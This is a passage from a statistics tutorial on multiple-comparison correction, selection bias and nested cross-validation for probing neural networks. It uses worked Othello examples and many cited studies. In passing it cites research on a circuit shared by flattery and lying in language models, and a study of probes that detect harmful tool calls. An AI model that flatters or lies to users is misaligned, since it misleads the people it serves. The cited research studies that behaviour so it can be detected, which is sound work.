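Researchers can game false discovery rate control by adding trivial targets to the family. Suppose a researcher adds ten to the ten in the earlier example, such as whether a given square is empty, all with p-values near zero. The seventh original p-value, 0.041, now has rank 17 of 20. Its Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff rises from 0.035 to 0.0425, so it becomes a discovery. Adding these targets doesn't change which of the original ten pass Holm's procedure, because after the trivial targets have passed, the cutoffs for the others are the same as before.

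Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and Yousefi (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, fixed their families before seeing the results that mattered. They trained small networks to predict how well variants of a protein function, and used linear probes to measure how easily one could read interactions between two, three or four parts of the protein from each layer. They compared several network designs, each trained with 20 random seeds. Their plan started with 17 tests, and before looking at the results for deeper networks they added 40 more and froze the list. The 57 tests form four families, with Holm's correction in each:

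- prediction accuracy (11 tests)
- interactions of three or four parts in the network's predictions (22 tests)
- probe scores for such interactions in the last layer (22 tests)
- probe scores for pairwise interactions at the input stage (2 tests)

One design combines information about pairs of positions at the input stage. Probes at that stage explained 0.247 more of the variance in pairwise interactions than probes of two simpler designs did (adjusted p = 0.00001). By the last layer, this advantage was gone and no comparison between designs was significant.

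Adding tests to a family makes its existing results less significant. Two comparisons of prediction accuracy between designs had adjusted p-values of 0.687 in a family of three tests and 1 in a family of 11. Neither was ever close to significant, but the grouping determined whether other results were. Adding a third hidden layer improved the predictions of two designs, with raw p-values of 0.010 and 0.015. In the family of 11, these became 0.081 and 0.105. If each design's two depth comparisons had formed their own family, they would have been 0.020 and 0.015. Benjamini–Hochberg over all 11 tests would also have found both significant. Nobody can say which grouping is correct, but the paper fixed its own in advance and lists the raw p-values, so readers can try others. With four families at 5% each, the chance of at least one false positive in the paper is up to 20%.

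A result can also remain significant after correction and still mean little. In one design, deeper networks had significantly higher probe scores for four-part interactions, but the scores were below zero at every depth, meaning the probes did worse than always predicting the average.

Studies that map a whole network often divide their tests into many small families and correct each one separately. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) tests, for every pair of layers in a language model, whether one layer predicts activity in 416 brain regions better than the other. It applies Benjamini–Hochberg to the 416 p-values separately for each pair. This suits the paper's question of how many regions differ for a given pair, but it would not suit a claim that at least one pair of layers differs. A model with 12 layers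 has 66 pairs, and about three of them would be expected to show a significant region even if no layers differed.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which looks for a circuit shared by flattery and lying, corrects for multiple comparisons across all combinations of six models and three kinds of intervention. Fourteen of the 18 pass. The paper attributes the other four to technical limits, such as a model already at ceiling, but still includes them in the correction and reports their values.

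### Whether to adjust at all

Some researchers think that adjusting for multiple comparisons does more harm than good. The epidemiologist Rothman (1990) made the best-known case in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*. He points out that a true null hypothesis has a 5% chance of rejection whether the researcher tests one hypothesis or a billion. He says adjustment protects against false positives but causes researchers to miss real effects. He also rejects its premise that chance is the default explanation for whatever one observes, because science assumes that nature follows regular laws.

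Correcting for many tests can make a researcher likely to miss a real effect. Suppose a probe has a true accuracy of 60% and is tested on 200 positions. As a single test, it needs 113 correct answers to be significant, which it gets 86% of the time. With Bonferroni correction over 12 tests, it needs 120 and succeeds 53% of the time. Over 480 tests, it needs 127 and succeeds 17% of the time.

*What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* objects to this dependence on how many other tests someone ran. It recommends simply describing which tests one performed and why. Savitz and Olshan (1998), in *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons*, think researchers should rarely use hypothesis tests and never use p-values.

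Rothman's point about the 5% is correct for a probe that the researcher named in advance. But the 63% probe is in the paper because it had the highest of 480 scores. The same score would be stronger evidence from a colleague who had tested only that probe, because they would have had only one chance to get a high score by luck.

His objection to treating chance as the default is stronger for probing, since few people believe that a network's activations are unrelated to its input. Frane replies that standard adjustments don't depend on every null hypothesis being true. Critics have compared Bonferroni to a doctor who orders 20 laboratory tests and learns only that some are abnormal. Frane says that this comparison describes a single overall test. Bonferroni tests each hypothesis separately and limits false positives even when only some null hypotheses are true.

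With more data, correction misses fewer real effects. With 1,000 independent test positions, the 60% probe passes Bonferroni over 480 tests more than 99% of the time. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) tests correction in searches that prompt AI models to find their behaviours. Without correction, one method reported an average of 6.55 behaviours per search, of which 1.98 held up when checked. With a variant of Benjamini–Hochberg, it reported 1.45, of which 1.28 held up. The correction removed about 96% of the false discoveries and a third of the real ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work it takes to check a false lead, which may be little for a researcher who can rerun a probe in minutes and a lot for readers who build on a published result.

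Both sides agree that papers should report the full search. If a paper gives all 480 scores, readers who reject adjustment can judge the probes one by one, and others can apply the correction they prefer to the family they choose. Savitz and Olshan's position also seems right for a complete grid that the text describes without singling out the highest cell. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), on testing causal explanations of networks, warns that confidence intervals are too optimistic when someone scans many components and picks the best. It recommends reporting both the plain estimates and the Bonferroni-corrected intervals, so that readers can see how much accounting for the selection widens the intervals.

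Researchers can still explore many targets and layers when they adjust for multiple tests. They can report the 63% probe as a lead, with its raw p-value of 0.00014, its adjusted p-value of 0.069 and the size of the search, and then test that one probe on 200 new games. To reach significance there, the probe needs 113 correct answers, instead of the 127 it needed after adjusting for the full search.

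## Estimating how good the winning target really is

In the search with a best score of 70%, the whole-search permutation test gave strong evidence that the activations carry information about the board, but its p-value doesn't measure how accurate the winning probe is. The 70% includes an unknown amount of selection inflation.

The shuffled searches give a rough limit on the inflation. Inflation is largest on average when there is no signal, so if the best scores in the shuffled searches average 57%, the real search inflates its best score by at most 7 points on average. 63% is therefore a cautious estimate of the winner's accuracy. A more accurate estimate requires data that wasn't used to choose the winner.

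### An untouched test set

The simplest method is to choose the target, layer and regularisation strength on one set of games, then score the chosen probe once on previously unused games. That score is an unbiased estimate of this probe's accuracy.

An accuracy estimate from new games can still be imprecise. With 200 new games and a true accuracy of 65%, the 95% interval is about 7 points either way, and narrowing it to 2 points either way takes about 2,200 games. Selection also makes a drop in accuracy on new games likely, so a fall from 70% to 65% is no reason to think that something went wrong.

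*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) applies this method to a choice among kinds of probe. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero. The paper tests whether probes on these features help someone who already has other probing methods. It selects the method with the best validation AUROC and reports that method's test AUROC, once with the sparse autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without.

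If they had chosen by test AUROC instead, adding candidates could never have lowered the reported AUROC, and even useless probes would have seemed to help. With selection on validation data, a useless candidate sometimes wins by luck and lowers the test score.

In *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, Boulesteix and Strobl (2009) recommend an untouched test set whenever possible but consider it practical only with about 150 examples or more. Researchers with fewer usually use cross-validation.

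### How much the best cross-validated score overstates

*Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits the statistician Stone with separating two uses of cross-validation, choosing a model and assessing one. The cross-validated error is close to unbiased for a classifier whose settings are fixed in advance, but the best of many cross-validated scores is inflated, like any other score picked for being the best.

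Several studies have measured the bias on gene-expression datasets, which have few patients and thousands of genes, much like a probing dataset with a few hundred prompts and thousands of activations. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, generated at least 1,000 random datasets in which the two classes did not differ. They tuned a classifier on each by cross-validation, then measured its true error on 20,000 new samples. Boulesteix and Strobl shuffled the labels of real data from two cancer studies 20 times. They ran 124 classifiers, built from ten standard methods by varying the settings and the way genes were preselected. Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation*, simulated small and larger samples.

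There was nothing to learn in any of these cases:

| Study | Examples | Features | Chosen from | Best cross-validated error | Error without selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varma and Simon | 40 | 6,000 | Settings of a shrunken-centroid classifier | 37.8% | 50% |
| Varma and Simon | 40 | 6,000 | Settings of a support vector machine | 41.7% | 50% |
| Boulesteix and Strobl | 62 | 2,000 | 124 classifiers | 31% | 43% |
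| Boulesteix and Strobl | 102 | 5,908 | 124 classifiers | 41% | 52% |
| Tibshirani and Tibshirani | 40 | 1,000 | Settings of a shrunken-centroid classifier | 38.4% | 50% |
| Tibshirani and Tibshirani | 400 | 100 | Settings of one of five classifiers | 47.3% to 50.3% | 50% |

A shrunken-centroid classifier pulls the class averages towards each other, then assigns each example to the class with the nearest average. Although it has only one setting, tuning it on 40 examples lowered the apparent error by 12 points. For both of Varma and Simon's classifiers, the bias exceeded 20 points in more than a fifth of the datasets.

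The last column for Boulesteix and Strobl is the median over all 124 classifiers. Relative to that median, the bias is 11 or 12 points in both datasets, even though their errors are 31% and 41%. The 31% comes from the smaller dataset, where 40 of the 62 patients had tumours, so always predicting "tumour" gives an error of 35%.

Most of the bias came from choosing among methods. With the preselection of genes held fixed, choosing among the ten methods and a few of their settings gave error rates of 34% and 46%. Tuning everything else as well lowered these only to 31% and 41%.

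Boulesteix and Strobl also ran their search on random subsamples of the real, unshuffled data. The lowest error was about 12% to 13% on one dataset and 5% to 6% on the other, whether they kept 60% of the patients or 95%. Smaller samples make each classifier worse, but they also spread the errors more widely, which makes the lowest one look better. The two effects roughly cancelled, so a researcher who looks only at the lowest error will not notice that the dataset has become too small.

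Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, trace the problem to the variance of the score used to choose the probe. They argue that low variance matters at least as much as lack of bias. When the score is noisy, the reported accuracy is too high and the chosen probe is often worse than another one in the list.

### Nested cross-validation

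Varma and Simon's remedy is to treat the search as part of the training. If tuning is a training step, cross-validation has to repeat it every time, on data that exclude the test examples. For the invented search, with all games available for cross-validation, the procedure is:

1. Divide the games into five parts.
2. Set one part aside. On the other four, run the inner loop, which cross-validates all 480 combinations of target, layer and regularisation strength and picks the one with the best average score.
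3. Retrain the chosen probe on all four parts.
4. Score it once on the part set aside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the five parts, and average the five scores. This is the outer loop.

With five inner parts, this takes 5 × 5 × 480 + 5 = 12,005 fits. The final probe comes from running the ordinary search once more on all the games.

Other steps that depend on the data, such as rescaling the activations or preselecting neurons, also belong inside the loop. *Correcting for selection bias via cross-validation in the classification of microarray data* (2008) calls an error rate "external" when the researcher redoes the gene selection on each training subset. Varma and Simon point out that choosing the genes once, on all the data, can bring the cross-validated error close to zero even when the classes don't differ.

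If the 480 probes were trained on games separate from the 200 held-out games, as in the invented search, the researcher doesn't need to retrain them. They can divide the held-out games into five parts, choose the best probe on four parts and score it on the fifth, then repeat this until every part has been used for scoring.

On data without signal, Varma and Simon's nested error for the shrunken-centroid classifier averaged 54.2%, against a true error of 50%. On data with signal, the support vector machine had a nested error of 35.3% and a true error of 32.0%. They attribute both gaps to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That can't explain the first gap, because without signal the true error is 50% for any number of samples. A more likely cause is that leaving out a single sample makes its class the smaller one in the training data, which is also why the Othello boards had to be held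 out in pairs.

#### What the nested score describes

Suppose target A wins the inner loop in three of the five rounds and target B in the other two, and the outer scores are 67.5%, 65%, 70%, 62.5% and 65%. Their mean, 66%, estimates how well a probe will do, on average, if someone runs this search on about this many games and keeps the winner. It is not the accuracy of target A, because two of the five scores belong to target B. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* makes the same point about cross-validation in general, that the error belongs to the algorithm that builds the model and not to one specific model. *Estimating misclassification error* advises against using cross-validation to estimate the error of one trained classifier.

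To make a claim about a particular target, the researcher can run nested cross-validation separately for each of the 12 targets, with the inner loop choosing only the layer and regularisation strength. Those choices then don't inflate any of the 12 scores, but picking the highest score introduces inflation again.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) uses nested selection to evaluate a linear probe that predicts whether a small Qwen model's code will pass its tests. The probe's input was the model's activations at the last token of each of 444 programming prompts, before the model had written any code. In each of 50 repetitions, Di Cicco held out a random fifth of the tasks, chose among eight layers and five regularisation strengths by fivefold cross-validation on the rest, and scored the chosen combination on the held-out fifth.

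The average AUROC was 0.881. Layer 30 won 16 of the 50 rounds, layer 29 won 13, and each of the eight layers won at least twice. As Di Cicco says, the 0.881 therefore describes the whole procedure of choosing a layer and then training the probe.

He gives the uncertainty as ±0.008, the 95% interval for the average over the 50 splits. All the splits draw on the same 444 tasks, so more splits would narrow the interval without adding information about new tasks. The standard formula for the uncertainty of an AUROC, with 178 tasks passed and 266 failed, gives about ±0.035. The probe's lead over a baseline that uses only prompt length (AUROC 0.657) is far larger than either uncertainty.

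### Correcting the best score without refitting

Tibshirani and Tibshirani propose a correction that uses only the scores from an ordinary cross-validation. In each fold (one of the *K* parts that take turns as the test data), the researcher looks at how much better some other candidate did than the overall winner. In terms of accuracy, let *a<sub>k</sub>*(*j*) be the accuracy of candidate *j* in fold *k*, and let *w* be the candidate with the best average. The estimated bias is

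(1/*K*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> [max<sub>*j*</sub> *a<sub>k</sub>*(*j*) − *a<sub>k</sub>*(*w*)],

and the researcher subtracts it from the winner's average accuracy. The idea is that choosing the winner of a single fold resembles choosing the winner of the whole dataset, and the other folds' favourite shows what an honest score in that fold looks like.

Here is an invented example with three targets and five folds of 40 games:

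| Fold | Target A | Target B | Target C | Best minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 70% | 65% | 0 |
| 2 | 70% | 75% | 60% | 5 |
| 3 | 65% | 70% | 70% | 5 |
| 4 | 75% | 65% | 70% | 0 |
| 5 | 65% | 67.5% | 60% | 2.5 |
| Average | 70% | 69.5% | 65% | 2.5 |

Target A wins with 70%, and the corrected estimate is 67.5%.

Tibshirani and Tibshirani tested the correction on real data, with 64 tissue samples for training and 64 for testing. The best cross-validated error was 4.7%. The correction raised it to 7.4%, and the error on the test samples was 8%. Over 100 repetitions, the corrected error averaged 7.3% and the test error averaged 7.8%.

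The correction can overshoot. In the simulation with 40 examples and no signal, a nearest-neighbour classifier had a best error of 43.0%, which the correction raised to 57.7% with ten folds and to 52.4% with five. Tibshirani and Tibshirani suspect that the ten folds were too small, with only four examples each. The number of folds may also matter for another reason. Suppose the candidates are equally good and their scores are independent, with standard deviation *σ* on the whole dataset. The best score then exceeds the true value by *cσ* on average, where *c* depends on the number of candidates. A single fold has only 1/*K* of the data, so scores on it have standard deviation *σ*√*K*, and the best exceeds the true value by *cσ*√*K*. The correction estimates the bias from the difference, which is *cσ*(√*K* − 1) on average, while the true bias is *cσ*. The correction is therefore exact for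 four folds, 1.24 times too large for five, and 2.16 times too large for ten. In the simulation it was 1.3 times too large with five folds and 2.1 times with ten.

Tibshirani and Tibshirani conclude that the bias matters only when features far outnumber examples. That fits their simulations, in which each classifier had a few settings to tune, but it is not a safe rule for a search over a dozen target definitions. In such a search, the number of candidates and the size of the test data determine the inflation, even if the training data are plentiful.

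### When choosing a layer costs little

Many probing papers search only over layers, and this often inflates the score very little. The inflation of 0.001 to 0.019 that Acharya and colleagues measured did not grow with model depth, probably because they probed 12 layers in every model. Their results changed by up to 0.021 when they spaced the layers differently and started the fitting from a different point, so layer selection mattered no more than these routine choices. Di Cicco's eight layers had cross-validated AUROCs between 0.873 and 0.878, and picking the best of several nearly tied, highly correlated scores adds little inflation. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict the properties of chemicals, likewise finds that selection bias can be negligible when only a few stable models are compared.

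Choosing a layer is risky when there is little data to choose with. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer at which a probe best predicts that a language model is about to make a harmful tool call, measured by balanced accuracy on 2,560 responses. For one of their models, only two of those responses contained a harmful call, and both came from the same family of requests. With so few positive examples, the balanced accuracy of a probe that guesses at random has a standard deviation of at least 18 points. The chosen layer may therefore be little better than a random pick, and Bonás and colleagues warn that the result for this model is unreliable.

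The choice also matters when the data for choosing differ from the data on which the probe will work. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* trained its probes for correct medical answers on textbook-style questions and measured how much AUROC they lost on the same questions in three other styles. The loss depends on the rule for choosing the layer:

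| Layer | Average loss of AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best layer for each model and each style, chosen on the test questions | 0.095 |
| One layer per model, with the best average over all four styles | 0.080 |
| One layer per model, chosen on textbook questions alone | 0.160 |

Someone who has to choose a layer before seeing the other styles can only use the last rule, which gives the largest loss. For the smallest model, the loss was 0.064 under the first rule and 0.177 under the last. Chance probably explains only part of the difference, because the layer that suits textbook prose may really be a poor one for clinical shorthand. The paper's main figures use the first rule, but its conclusion holds under either, since the probes lost 0.21 when moved to a different medical exam.

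A researcher can also avoid choosing a layer. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) trains a probe on every layer except the earliest, then a small classifier that combines their scores. An inner loop ensures that the classifier learns only from scores for examples the probes had not seen, and an outer loop measures the combined performance. The researchers fixed all penalties beforehand, so nothing is left to select, but the method no longer identifies any one layer.

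### Comparing two target definitions

Target A scored 70% on the 200 held-out games and target B 69.5%. To find out whether A is really more decodable, the researcher should compare the two probes game by game, because both were tested on the same games. Suppose the results are as follows:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 110 | 30 |
| A wrong | 29 | 31 |

The 141 games on which both probes were right or both were wrong provide no evidence about which is better. Of the remaining 59, one probe alone was right on 30 and the second alone on 29. The difference in their scores is therefore (30 − 29)/200, or half a point, with a standard error of about √(30 + 29)/200, or 3.8 points. Treating the scores as if they came from different games would give a standard error of 4.6 points. If the probes had disagreed on only nine games, the standard error would be 1.5 points, so comparing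 them game by game helps most when they rarely disagree. At the current rate of disagreement, measuring the difference to within half a point would take about 45,000 games. If each game supplies several positions, the researcher averages the difference within each game first.

Raw accuracy may be the wrong thing to compare, because the baseline, the record of disc placement, predicts target A much better than target B. The researcher can use the same pairing to compare the probes' gains over that baseline. For each game, the researcher subtracts the baseline's result from the probe's result to get the gain for each target, then subtracts target B's gain from target A's.

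#### Repeating the selection

This calculation treats the two probes as given, but each is the best of 40 combinations of layer and regularisation strength. With other games, other combinations might have won. The researcher can include that uncertainty by resampling:

1. Draw 200 games at random from the 200, with replacement. Some games appear more than once, and about 73 don't appear at all.
2. For each target, choose the layer and regularisation strength on the drawn games.
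3. Score both chosen probes on the games that weren't drawn, and record the difference.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times.

If the probes also train on the drawn games, all copies of a game have to stay in the same fold. The share of repetitions in which A beats B shows how stable the ranking is, but it isn't a p-value, partly because each repetition includes only about 73 games for scoring.

*Validating the validation* cites Varoquaux's simulations, in which the standard error across cross-validation folds was considerably too small. The alternative of running an ordinary test on the differences between A and B in each of five folds could therefore overstate the evidence that they differ.

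#### Equal effort for both sides

Both definitions should get the same layers, regularisation strengths and games for choosing among them. Suppose the researcher tries three cutoffs for target A and one version of target B, which means training 120 probes for A and 40 for B. If all the probes perform at chance and their scores are independent, the best of the 120 will beat the best of the 40 by about 1.4 points on average. Nested selection removes that advantage from the score, but a longer search can still find a better probe, so the comparison would still partly reflect how much the researcher searched for each target.

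The same problem arises when researchers compare kinds of probe. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* chose each behaviour's layer with a simple probe, the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and then tested logistic regression at the same layer. The paper acknowledges that this mildly favours the simple probe. Logistic regression still detected two of the three behaviours better on new kinds of data, and this result is more convincing because the bias favoured the simple probe.

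In the medical study, the bias favors the conclusion. The researchers compared linear probes with a small nonlinear network at the layer that was best for the linear probe. The network's AUROC was 0.037 higher on average, but they concluded that it found no meaningful additional signal because its score fell within the linear probe's confidence interval in 15 of 16 conditions. The network had one fixed size, and its layer was not chosen to suit it, so its real advantage may be larger. Checking whether its score falls within the linear probe's interval is also a weak test here, since both probes were scored on the same questions and a paired difference would be more precise. Di Cicco was more careful with his prompt-length baseline. He tried three nonlinear models, tuned each in the same inner folds, and found that none beat logistic regression.

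### The price of splitting a small dataset

Holding out games to get an unbiased score leaves fewer for finding the right target. Suppose one of 12 independent targets has a true accuracy of 60%, the others are at 50%, and the researcher has 200 games besides the training games. The researcher could search on all 200 and use the whole-search permutation test, or search on 100 and test only the winner on the other 100.

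| Design | Picks the 60% target | Finds it significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Search and permutation test on all 200 games | 86% | 53% |
| Search on 100 games, test on the other 100 | 65% | 40% |

Splitting the data is worse for both choosing a target and testing it. The choice relies on noisier scores, and the test uses only half the data, though it no longer needs a correction for 12 targets. The split does give an unbiased score for the winner, but with 100 games that score has a 95% interval of almost 10 points either way.

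The researcher can avoid most of the loss by using all 200 games for both the permutation test and the five-part shortcut. The permutation test shows whether the search found anything. The five-part shortcut, in which the researcher repeatedly chooses a target on 160 games and scores it on the other 40, estimates accuracy. In this example the estimate averages 58% rather than 60% because the search picks a useless target about one time in five, a risk that a researcher with only 200 games also runs.
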